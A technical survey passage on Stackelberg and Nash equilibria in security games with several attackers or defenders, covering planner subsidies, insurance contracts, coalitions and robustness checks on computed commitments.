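Trejo, Clempner and Poznyak (2015), in *Computing the Stackelberg/Nash Equilibria Using the Extraproximal Method*, analyse an iteration for such games. Each round has two half-steps. In the first, every player finds a trial strategy that improves his objective, with a penalty for moving far from his current strategy. In the second, he starts again from his current strategy and improves it against the others' trial strategies. Using the trial strategies helps to keep the players from cycling without reaching an equilibrium. The iteration also updates multipliers that enforce the equilibrium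 conditions.

In *Handling a Kullback-Leibler Divergence Random Walk for Scheduling Effective Patrol Strategies*, Solis, Clempner and Poznyak extend the method to several defenders. They assume that everyone's costs and transition probabilities are known, that costs are convex, and that each player's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where he starts. They add a small quadratic term, the Tikhonov regularisation from the previous section, which is supposed to make the equilibrium unique.

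That claim is doubtful for their model, because the players' average costs multiply their time shares together. A product ab is convex in a and in b separately but not jointly, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but ¼ halfway between them. Adding (δ/2)(a² + b²) makes it jointly convex only if δ is at least 1, and their numerical example starts with δ = 0.005. At c = 4/7, the game with shared spoils has two equilibria in which the attackers choose different targets, one for each way of assigning attackers to targets. Each attacker would lose 1.71 by switching, so a small quadratic term removes neither equilibrium. An iteration may converge to one of several equilibria without showing that the others exist.

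Their example has two agencies and two thieves who move among five ports. An agency catches a thief when both are at the same port, and neither knows where the other is heading. The example was simulated and not tried with a port authority. *Using the extraproximal method for computing the shortest-path mixed Lyapunov equilibrium* (Clempner and Poznyak, 2017) describes a related method in which attackers know only part of the defender's strategy. This method converts the problem into a potential game.

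### What deployed systems assume

None of the well-documented deployed systems models attackers who play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* says that ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender is uncertain about the adversary's type. IRIS, which assigns United States air marshals to flights, uses a Stackelberg model with one attacker who strikes one target.

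PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols, doesn't assume that attackers are perfectly rational, but it doesn't model a game among them either. An and Tambe (2012) report that it has been in use in Boston since April 2011 and is based on quantal response, a model in which an attacker chooses better targets more often but sometimes makes mistakes. At that time, GUARDS, for airport security, was still under evaluation, and the Los Angeles sheriff's department was testing TRUSTS on the metro.

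In 2016, Gholami and colleagues wrote that security agencies had deployed these games against "a single adversary or multiple, independent adversaries". Neither case requires an equilibrium among attackers. A later or unpublished system could be an exception, but there is no public field evidence on how well a Nash model predicts the behavior of several attackers. Before relying on such a model, an agency would need evidence that attackers know enough about one another to reach an equilibrium and that they change targets in response to one another's plans.

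## Coordinating several defenders who choose for themselves

Several agencies may face the same attacker, each with its own guards and its own view of which targets matter. A planner above them, such as a ministry, may be unable to assign the guards, but it can offer subsidies or set rules before the agencies choose, which makes it the leader and the defending agencies its followers.

### Guards that push the attacker elsewhere

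*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies defenders who each own one target and choose how often to guard it. The attacker observes these choices and strikes the least-guarded target, picking at random if several tie. Suppose there are ten defenders, the owner of a target loses 10 if an attack on it succeeds, and guarding a target all the time costs 2.

If all ten guard equally often, but not always, each has a one in ten chance of being the victim. A defender who guards slightly more than the rest spends almost nothing extra and sends the attacker to someone else. The others have the same incentive, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to guard all the time. Nobody then cuts back, because the attacker would strike whoever did. Together they spend 20 to prevent a loss of 10, so they would be better off with no guards.

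If guarding cost 20 instead, there would be no equilibrium. A defender who guards all the time would rather stop and lose 10, but at any lower common level each wants to guard slightly more than the others. The defenders come closest to an equilibrium when they all guard half the time, because none can then gain more than 0.5 by deviating.

In the first version, the ten defenders' total cost is twice the lowest possible, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of defenders. Lou and his co-authors find it surprising that the ratio stays bounded in a more general model, but the bound comes more from using a ratio than from how the defenders behave. If each defender also lost 1 whatever happened, their choices would not change and their total cost would still be 10 above the lowest possible, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

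Defenders can also guard too little. In a power grid, a failure at one site may spread to its neighbours, so guarding it protects other owners too. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets and computed approximate equilibria. When failures spread easily, the defenders mostly under-invested, and the results were worst with an intermediate number of defenders. When each target had its own owner, investment came much closer to the optimum, probably because the incentive to push the attacker elsewhere offset the incentive to rely on others. A planner therefore needs to know which incentive is stronger before deciding whether to encourage or discourage guarding.

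### Defenders who share the same targets

Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, let every defender guard any target. All defenders choose at the same time. The attacker observes the resulting coverage and strikes one target. If defender f guards target t with probability $y_{ft}$, independently of the others, the coverage is

$$c_t = 1 - \prod_f (1 - y_{ft}).$$

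In a *Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium*, no defender gains by moving his own guards, given that the attacker will respond to the change. This differs from a Stackelberg–Nash equilibrium in that the players who reach a Nash equilibrium move first.

The attacker is usually indifferent between several targets, so the defenders need an assumption about how he breaks ties. Gan and his co-authors let each defender expect the attacker to choose whichever of the tied targets is worst for that defender. If defenders instead expected ties to be broken in their favor, two of them could each leave their own target unguarded, believing the attacker would choose the other's.

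Suppose that two defenders with one guard each protect targets A, B and C, which the attacker values equally. Whatever the coverage, defender 1 fears an attack on A most and one on C least, while defender 2 has the opposite ranking. The algorithm picks a common level of coverage, and each defender in turn raises targets to that level, starting with the one where he most fears an attack. A binary search finds the level c that uses up all the guards. Defender 1 puts c on A, defender 2 puts c on C, and each puts the remaining 1 − c on B. This gives B a combined coverage of 1 − c², which equals c when c ≈ 0.618.

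| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender 1** | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
| **Defender 2** | 0 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| **Coverage** | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

One defender then guards B slightly less, so that the attacker strikes there. Defender 1 would prefer an attack on C, but he has no guards there to withdraw, and taking guards from A would draw the attack to A. The same is true of Defender 2 with A and C swapped. This is still not an exact equilibrium, because the defender who reduced B's coverage would gain by reducing it less, and a smaller reduction is always possible. The game has no exact equilibrium.

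Deciding whether a game of this kind has an exact equilibrium is NP-hard. But Gan and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria exist for any desired accuracy if every defender wants every attack to fail. They also give a polynomial-time method for approximating the profile these equilibria approach, even when the defenders' rankings change with coverage.

The proof assumes that each guard protects one target. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) shows that when guards follow schedules covering several targets, even quite restricted games may have no equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if guards may skip any part of their schedules, and with two defenders it can be found in polynomial time.

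### A planner as a third level

In these games the defenders lead and the attacker follows. A planner above the defenders adds another level. She commits to x, the defenders respond with y, and the attacker responds to the coverage. The methods in the earlier sections only work if the defenders have an equilibrium for each x, but they may not have one when the attacker always picks the best target.

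Predictions about such an attacker are also sensitive to small errors. In the example, a tiny error in estimating how much the attacker values A could mean that the attack happens there, which is defender 1's worst outcome. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) add in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* that pessimistic defenders hold beliefs that can't all be true, since each may expect a different target to be hit.

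They replace the attacker's best response with attack probabilities that change smoothly with coverage, and assume that the attacker rarely hits a target clearly worse for it than the best one. Their algorithm leaves one target clearly more exposed than the others. In the example, the defenders could cover A and C with probability 0.63 and B with probability 0.603. If no defender can then gain more than ζ by deviating, an error of η in the payoffs or the attack probabilities raises this limit to at most ζ + bη. The constant b depends on the game and can be large if the attacker reacts sharply to small differences.

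Smoothing also helps the planner, because it gives her a formula for the attacker's behaviour that she can substitute into the defenders' payoffs. This leaves the familiar problem of one leader and several followers.

### Paying defenders to move their guards

*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* takes this approach in two simulated tests, one with defenders and one with customers of an insurer.

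| | Security | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 5 defenders | 10 customers |
| Each follower chooses | effort on 50 of 100 targets | one level of protection |
| Leader chooses | 250 reimbursements | 10 premiums and 10 compensation amounts |
| Constraint | expected payments within a budget | customers no worse off than without cover |
| Random games | 100 | 30 |

In the security test, each defender has 10 units of effort to divide among his 50 targets, with at most one unit on each. The attacker strikes target t with probability

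$$p_t = \frac{e^{a_t - 5c_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s - 5c_s}},$$

where $a_t$ is how attractive the target is. If two equally attractive targets have coverage 0.5 and 0.3, the attacker is 2.7 times as likely to strike the second.

The planner promises defender f a payment $x_{ft} \ge 0$ if an attack on target t succeeds. With $U_{ft} < 0$ for the defender's loss and $U_t < 0$ for the planner's, their payoffs are

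$$\sum_t (U_{ft} + x_{ft})(1 - c_t)\,p_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t U_t\,(1 - c_t)\,p_t,$$

and the planner's budget B requires

$$\sum_{f,t} x_{ft}\,(1 - c_t)\,p_t \le B.$$

What she spends therefore depends on where the defenders put their effort and where the attacker strikes.

A defender who expects compensation for a loss at target t has less reason to guard t, so a planner who wants more effort there should compensate him for losses at his other targets. The model sets no upper limit on individual payments, but a real scheme would need one, because a defender paid more than he lost would profit from a successful attack.

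The gradient method gave the planner a clearly higher payoff than the alternatives and kept budget violations low. SLSQP, Knitro and a trust-region method, applied to the optimistic single-level reformulation, did not meaningfully improve on paying nothing. SLSQP stayed within the budget only because it barely moved from that starting point. The paper graphs payoffs and violations without listing the values, so the advantage is hard to measure precisely.

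The test is good evidence that derivatives help a planner who controls 250 payments. But the defenders' payoffs aren't concave, so the defenders may have no equilibrium, and a point that satisfies their KKT conditions may not be an equilibrium.

Simulated data can't show how much subsidies would achieve in practice. In the simulations, the planner's losses and each defender's losses are independent random numbers between 0 and 10, so the planner and the defenders often disagree about which targets matter. A ministry and its park authorities probably agree more often, which would leave less for subsidies to correct. The simulated planner also knows every defender's losses and the attacker's formula exactly, while a ministry would have to estimate both. It would also need evidence that agencies move guards in response to payments.

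### Insuring firms that protect one another

In the second test, each customer buys protection $y_f$ against cyberattacks, which also makes attacks on the others less likely. The probability of an attack on customer f is

$$q_f = \sigma\Big(vL_f - \sum_g w_{fg}\, y_g\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $L_f$ is his loss, v measures how strongly attackers prefer valuable victims, and $w_{fg}$ is the effect of customer g's protection on f. Losses are between 50 and 100, and a unit of protection costs between 5 and 10. A customer's own protection has a weight between 1 and 2, and each other customer's has a weight between 0 and 1.

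The insurer charges a premium $\rho_f$ and pays $I_f$ after an attack. If a unit of protection costs $d_f$, the customer's payoff is

$$-d_f y_f - \rho_f - (L_f - I_f)\,q_f - \gamma\,|L_f - I_f|\sqrt{q_f(1 - q_f)}.$$

The last term represents his dislike of risk, with γ = 0.01 in the paper's appendix. The insurer maximises premiums minus expected compensation. She chooses only 20 variables, and SLSQP and Knitro made some progress on this problem, but their solutions mostly gave lower revenue than the gradient method's. Across the tests, the alternatives generally violated the constraints more than the gradient method did, often by orders of magnitude.

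The participation constraint requires each customer to do at least as well with the contract as without it, and it simplifies to

$$\rho_f \le I_f q_f + \gamma\,\big(L_f - |L_f - I_f|\big)\sqrt{q_f(1 - q_f)}.$$

The insurer's expected profit from a customer is therefore at most $\gamma L_f/2$, which is 0.5 for a loss of 100 when γ = 0.01. A violation that is small compared with the losses could still exceed all of her legitimate profit, so revenue and violations have to be judged together.

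The constraint is also too weak, because it compares the contract with going uninsured at the *same* level of protection. For example, a single customer might face a loss of 100, a protection cost of 5 per unit and an attack probability of σ(2 − y). Without insurance he would buy about 4.9 units, and his protection and expected losses would total about 30. With full compensation he buys none, the attack probability rises to 88%, and the constraint allows a premium of about 88. He would refuse this contract because going uninsured costs him much less. The constraint should use the best payoff he could get after refusing, which requires solving his problem a second time, without insurance.

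### Pooling the guards

Instead of paying the defenders, a planner could ask them to hand over their guards. If two defenders each guard a target half the time, independently at random, its coverage is 0.75, but if they take turns it is 1. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) studies an authority that allocates everyone's guards in this way. With targets A, B and C, the authority could raise the coverage of all three from 0.618 to 2/3.

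The defenders want different things, and the authority may have to ask them what they want. It can steer the attack to one target by covering that target slightly less than the others, so its decision resembles an election in which the defenders vote on where the attacker should strike. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if any of three or more candidates can win, the only voting rule that never rewards a dishonest vote is one in which a single voter decides. If a single defender decided where the attacker strikes, the others might do worse than without coordination. The paper proves that with three or more targets, no mechanism can both make honesty optimal and guarantee every defender at least what he gets in his worst uncoordinated equilibrium.

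If the authority knows the defenders' payoffs, it can start from an uncoordinated equilibrium and solve a linear program for each target t:

$$\max_c \; \sum_f u_f(c, t)$$

subject to three conditions: every defender gets at least his equilibrium payoff, the attacker finds no target better than t, and the total coverage doesn't exceed the number of guards. The authority then uses the best of these solutions. In the example it steers the attack to B, since an attack on A or C would leave one defender worse off than before. It doesn't even need to ask for payoffs, because both defenders benefit from more coverage at B. The paper proves that this shortcut works whenever the authority knows an equilibrium in which every target has coverage strictly between 0 and 1, and the defenders' rankings don't depend on coverage.

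An authority that can only recommend where to send guards also needs the defenders to comply. In the example, they would comply. The authority can rotate through three plans, guarding A and B, A and C, or B and C, without ever asking defender 1 to guard C or defender 2 to guard A.

The paper also gives an example where this fails, with three defenders, one guard each, and five targets. An efficient plan covers each of two targets with probability 21/31, which takes about 1.35 guards. If the plan also gives every defender his uncoordinated payoff, the attack must fall on a third target. Two of the defenders would prefer an attack on one of the first two targets, so they would ignore any recommendation to guard those targets. Only the remaining defender would guard them, and he has one guard, which is too few for the plan.

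### Defenders who form coalitions

Defenders may also coordinate without a planner. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus) studies which groups would form. A coalition pools its guards and acts as one defender. Whether it lasts depends on what its members expect the others to do if some of them leave.

Mutzari and colleagues prove that an approximately stable arrangement always exists in their smoothed model if the defenders who remain will retaliate against any group that leaves, even when doing so hurts themselves. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding such an arrangement.

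If the others instead split up and each act in their own interest, there may be no stable arrangement. In the paper's example, four defenders with one guard each protect six targets that the attacker values equally. Defenders 1 and 2 get at most 1 if the attacker chooses one of targets 1 to 3, and at least 5 if it chooses one of targets 4 to 6. For defenders 3 and 4, the two groups of targets are swapped.

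If defenders 1 and 2 leave together, they can take turns so that each of targets 1 to 3 has coverage 2/3. Defenders 3 and 4, acting separately, can't cover all of targets 4 to 6 that well, so the attack almost certainly falls on one of those targets and defenders 1 and 2 get at least 4 each. Defenders 3 and 4 can do the same by leaving together and covering targets 4 to 6. But wherever the attack falls, a member of one pair gets at most 6 and a member of the other at most 1. Their payoffs total at most 7, so they can't both get 4.

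If these payoffs are in money, the four defenders together get at most 14 but need at least 16 to stay together. To keep them together, a planner would have to add at least 2 and pay it only if neither pair left.

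## Checking a computed strategy

A solver returns a commitment x, a profile y for the followers and a payoff u(x, y) for the leader. The leader can run four checks before relying on these results. Most of the checks are much easier than the original problem because x is fixed.

1. Keep x and y fixed and compute how much each follower could gain by deviating alone. A clearly positive gain means that y isn't an equilibrium.
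2. Keep x fixed and compute the best and the worst equilibrium for the leader. If they differ, her payoff depends on which one the followers reach. If there is none, a guarantee "at every equilibrium" is empty.
3. Compare her payoff with a valid upper bound. A payoff above the bound reveals an error in the model, and one far below it may mean that a better commitment exists.
4. Change x slightly and repeat the first two checks. If the payoff collapses, the plan needs more precision than the leader may be able to deliver.

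### Gains from deviating

In a finite game, follower f's gain is the difference between his best-response value and what he expects from his part of y:

$$\max_j e_{fj} - \sum_j y_{fj}\, e_{fj}.$$

In the heads-or-tails game, the leader can get at most 0.52. Suppose that a solver with a loose tolerance returns x = 0.5, $y_1 = 0.5$ and $y_2 = 0.39$, a profile that would give her 0.53. Follower 1 expects 0.585 from heads and 0.61 from tails, so he would gain 0.0125 by always playing tails. The profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and the leader cannot rely on the extra 0.01.

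For continuous or integer decisions, the leader should solve each follower's original problem to global optimality, with the other followers' decisions fixed. Testing the KKT conditions again would repeat any error in the reformulation. For example, in the market where follower 1 can run only plants of 30 units, an output of 22.5 satisfies those conditions.

The error can be large even when the gain is very small. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one follower. The leader chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 1 and 10. The follower chooses $a$ between 0 and $x_1$ and $b$ between $-x_2$ and $x_2$, and the leader gets $x_1 - 2a + b$. The follower's payoff contains the term $-s\,(x_1 + x_2 - a - b)$, where $s$ is another of his variables. His constraints force $s$ to be positive, so he always chooses $a = x_1$ and $b = x_2$.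 The leader then gets $x_2 - x_1$, which is at most 9.

But s can be as small as about $2^{-32}$ when the follower has eight variables. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ accepts s = 0, which makes the follower indifferent to a and b. The optimistic solution is then $x_1 = x_2 = 10$ with a = 0 and b = 10, and the leader's computed payoff is 20. If she plays it, the follower's true response gives her 0.

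The first check hardly helps here, because a follower would lose only about two billionths by choosing a = 0. A real follower might not notice such a small loss either, so the leader should be suspicious of the exact solution too. For linear problems, however, Beck and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on the solver's output, the distance from that output to a truly feasible solution is at most proportional to the tolerance. When the followers' problems are nonconvex, they recommend checking solutions afterwards.

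### Choosing the right upper bound

The bound in the third check has to match the leader's assumption about the followers. In the game with tables I and II, r = 0.49 gives her 7.45, while the linear program for correlated commitments gives a bound of 10. Most of that gap comes from her pessimistic assumption, under which the supremum is 7.5, only 0.05 more than she gets.

A bound is invalid if it comes from a model whose big-M constant is too small, and gradient methods don't provide a bound. A stationary point like the one in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* should do well on the first check but may do badly on the third.

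### A plan that passes until the followers make small mistakes

The commitment r = 0.49 passes the first three checks, because (T, R) is the only equilibrium there. It fails the fourth, because at r = 0.51 the followers may play (B, L), which gives the leader a payoff of 1.

This can happen even if the leader plays her strategy correctly. At r = 0.49, each follower gets 0.50 at (B, L) and would get 0.51 by switching alone. Followers who tolerate a loss of 0.01 may therefore settle there, and the leader then gets 1 instead of the computed 7.45. Both followers would be much better off at (T, R), so this is most likely if they are already playing (B, L) out of habit and neither sees a reason to switch first.

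Trying a few random changes to x can miss the one direction in which the leader's payoff collapses. If the followers play only pure strategies, she can compute a margin of safety. For every pair of follower actions that isn't an equilibrium and would give her less than the computed payoff, she finds the most that either follower could gain by deviating. The margin is the smallest of these gains, here 0.01. If D is the difference between a follower's largest and smallest payoffs, moving a probability of η between the leader's actions changes any gain from deviating by at most 2Dη. None of these pairs can become an equilibrium as long as 2Dη is below the margin. With D = 2, this certifies changes in r smaller than 0.0025, although the true limit is 0.01.

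### An equilibrium that vanishes

In that game a change in x creates a bad equilibrium. It can also destroy a good one, as in the second game by Coniglio and colleagues. The optimistic plan r = ½ promises 2μ there, at an equilibrium that exists for no other r. If the leader plays r = ½ + ε instead, only the other equilibrium remains, and she gets

$$\frac{1 + \mu}{2} + (\mu - 1)\,\epsilon.$$

With μ = 100, the plan is supposed to give the leader 200, but she gets about 50.5 after a perturbation of any size. The pessimistic plan r = 1 guarantees her 100.

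The first two checks already give a warning. An equilibrium can exist at a single point between 0 and 1 only if one deviation becomes profitable as soon as r rises and another as soon as it falls, so at r = ½ the gain from each deviation is exactly zero. The second check also finds the other equilibrium, which exists at r = ½ too. Nearly rational followers might help an optimistic leader here, because they could stay at the good outcome when r is slightly off, but they need not choose it in the first place.

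### Planning for followers who nearly best-respond

The leader can allow for small mistakes by the followers when she computes her strategy, instead of testing the strategy for them afterwards. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) does this for one follower. It assumes that he may choose any action whose payoff to him is less than δ below that of his best action, and that he picks the one that is worst for the leader. An optimal commitment always exists because this bound is strict. If he could also choose actions exactly δ below his best, the leader might again have a supremum that no strategy attains.

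Their main bound uses the inducibility gap Δ, the largest number such that for every follower action, some leader strategy makes it better than all his others by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the optimistic value. The proof gives the strategy. Let x* be the optimistic commitment, j* the response it relies on, and x' a strategy that makes j* better by Δ. She plays

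$$\Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\Big)\, x^* + \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\, x'.$$

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, x* is the even split, x' is always playing D, and Δ = 1. The formula gives D a probability of ½ + δ/2, and the leader gets 2.5 − δ/2. So her earlier choice of 0.51, which gives her 2.49, protects her against any mistake that lowers the follower's payoff by less than 0.02.

This simple strategy is safe, but it is not always the best safe strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best one closely is NP-hard, although their exact algorithm is practical when the follower has few actions. They also give a game in which the optimistic strategy and the strategy that protects against *every* follower action each fall short of the robust value by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

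The bound does not carry over to several followers. With one follower, the leader's robust value normally approaches the optimistic value as δ shrinks to zero. With the followers in tables I and II, it approaches 7.5 instead of 10, because shifting x slightly from r = 1 doesn't remove (B, L) from the followers' equilibria. If the followers play pure strategies, the leader can set ε to δ in the exact pessimistic algorithm. The resulting plan is safe, but not always the best safe plan. In this game it is r = ½ − δ.

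Li and colleagues define the leader's value in a similar way for several followers, as the limit of her worst payoff over ε-equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than ε. In one of their examples this limit is far below the usual pessimistic value. Two followers choose nonnegative numbers, and each gets

$$s = \frac{y_1}{1 + y_1} \cdot \frac{y_2}{1 + y_2}.$$

The leader chooses x and gets 4x − x² − 2sx, where s is the payoff each follower receives. The followers' only exact equilibrium is (0, 0), because if one follower chooses a positive number, the other can always gain by raising their own. A leader who assumes they play it would choose x = 2 and expect 4. But if both followers choose 99, each gets 0.98 and could gain less than 0.01 by switching, while the leader gets about 0.08. The robust choice is x = 1, which guarantees the leader a payoff of 1.

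The example depends on unlimited choices. In a finite game, the near-equilibria at any fixed x approach exact ones as ε shrinks, so the limit equals the ordinary pessimistic value. For a given positive ε, the difference can still be large.

A follower's mistakes can also break the leader's constraints. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) addresses this problem. In the market with a price cap of 30, the leader produces 50 units, follower 1 produces 20, and the price is exactly 30. If follower 1 tolerates a loss of 1 in profit, he may produce only 19, which raises the price to 31. If the leader produces 52 units instead, the price stays at or below 30 for any output within follower 1's tolerance. The leader then earns 988 instead of 1,000 if follower 1 plays his exact best response.

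Followers who learn by trial and error may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Many learning rules lead only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over everyone's actions from which no player gains by switching in advance to one fixed action. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies an employer who pays each of several agents a share of the reward they produce together. When extra effort adds less to the reward the more the agents already do, the employer can take any contract with a good pure equilibrium and rescale the shares so that *every* coarse correlated equilibrium gives her at least a constant fraction of the original payoff. For a somewhat broader class of rewards, called XOS, no such guarantee is possible. A leader with several followers can therefore sometimes protect herself against all equilibria,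 but this depends on the structure of the game, and the guaranteed fraction may be small.

### Followers who misread the leader's strategy

An attacker who watches a checkpoint sees a series of draws, not the probabilities behind them. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, model a single follower who sees N of the leader's plays and best-responds to the frequencies. In Conitzer's game he plays R if he has seen D more than half the time, which gives the leader these expected payoffs:

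| Probability of D | Exact observation | 101 plays seen | 10,001 plays seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 with a favourable tie | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 1.65 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.40 |

When the leader splits evenly between U and D, more observations don't help, because half of all records still show more U than D. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that mixed optimal commitments are fragile in this way in most games that aren't zero-sum. Their remedy is to move x a little into the region where the desired response is strictly best, moving it less when the follower sees more. In zero-sum games, poor observation can't hurt the leader, because the follower's mistakes only help her.

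With several followers, it matters whether they see the same record. Suppose both followers in the game with tables I and II see the same 101 plays and choose (B, L) whenever the record makes it look like an equilibrium. At r = 0.49 they choose it 42% of the time and the leader's expected payoff is 4.74, while at r = 0.4 they choose it about 2% of the time and her expected payoff is 6.87. If each follower has his own record, he also has to guess what the other has seen, and the model in which the followers share one slightly wrong estimate of x no longer applies.

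### Uncertain payoffs

The same tolerance covers errors in the payoffs. If the leader's estimate of every follower payoff is off by at most η, then in any true equilibrium no follower could gain more than 2η by switching actions, according to her estimates. A strategy that is safe for all gains up to 2η is therefore safe against these errors, however many followers there are. It may be overcautious, because it also protects her against combinations of mistakes that no single set of true payoffs would produce.

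This reasoning assumes that the followers know their own payoffs. *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that when a follower is uncertain too, it matters when he decides. In its example, the leader's robust choice is x = 1 if the follower must decide before the uncertainty resolves. If he decides afterwards, x = 1 is no longer feasible and the leader has to choose x = 1.5.

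### Pure or unstable commitments

For games with one follower, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. They prove that for almost all payoffs, the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

The leader's payoff is linear on each region of her strategies where one follower action is best, so a unique optimum lies at a corner of such a region. If that corner isn't a pure strategy, it must also touch the region of a second action. The follower is then indifferent between the two actions, but the leader's payoffs from them would be equal only by coincidence. The gap between these payoffs is usually not small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that her optimal commitment is mixed and has a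 gap of at most g is at most proportional to g/W. At the even split in Conitzer's game, the gap is 2. A small error at the corner can therefore change her payoff sharply, but she can secure nearly the optimal value by moving slightly away from it.

Bulinski and colleagues prove this only for one follower. It doesn't extend to several followers if "unstable" means that another equilibrium gives the leader less. With tables I and II, the optimistic commitment r = 1 is pure, but the other equilibrium, (B, L), lowers the leader's payoff from 10 to 1. In the heads-or-tails game, where the followers mix, the optimal commitment x = ½ is mixed, yet the followers have only one equilibrium and it changes smoothly with x. Both results survive small changes to the payoffs, so neither game is a rare exception. With several followers, a pure commitment is therefore no evidence of safety, and the leader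 has to run the second and fourth checks.

### The price of robustness

Part of the leader's loss comes from switching from the optimistic plan to one whose payoff doesn't fall if the followers play a different equilibrium. This switch lowers the leader's payoff by just over 2.5 with tables I and II, and by half the optimistic payoff in the game with parameter μ.

After that, the leader's payoff falls a little further with each increase in the safety margin. The next table shows how much payoff she gives up for a margin of 0.1, which means that unwanted behaviour would leave some follower at least 0.1 worse off.

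| Game | Value with no margin | Safe strategy | Value with the margin | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables I and II | 7.5 | r = 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Conitzer's two-by-two game | 2.5 | D with probability 0.55 | 2.45 | 0.05 |
| Two attackers who share the spoils | −4.36 | coverage 0.736 of target 1 | −4.42 | 0.05 |

Playing safe lowers the leader's payoff ten times as much in the first game, because the action that makes (B, L) stable is also the one that gives her the highest payoff. Whether she should play safe depends on how likely the mistakes are. Moving from r = 0.49 to r = 0.4 lowers her payoff by 0.45 if nothing goes wrong, and raises it by 6 if the followers would settle on (B, L) at r = 0.49 but not at r = 0.4. She should move if she thinks the chance of the second case is above 7%.
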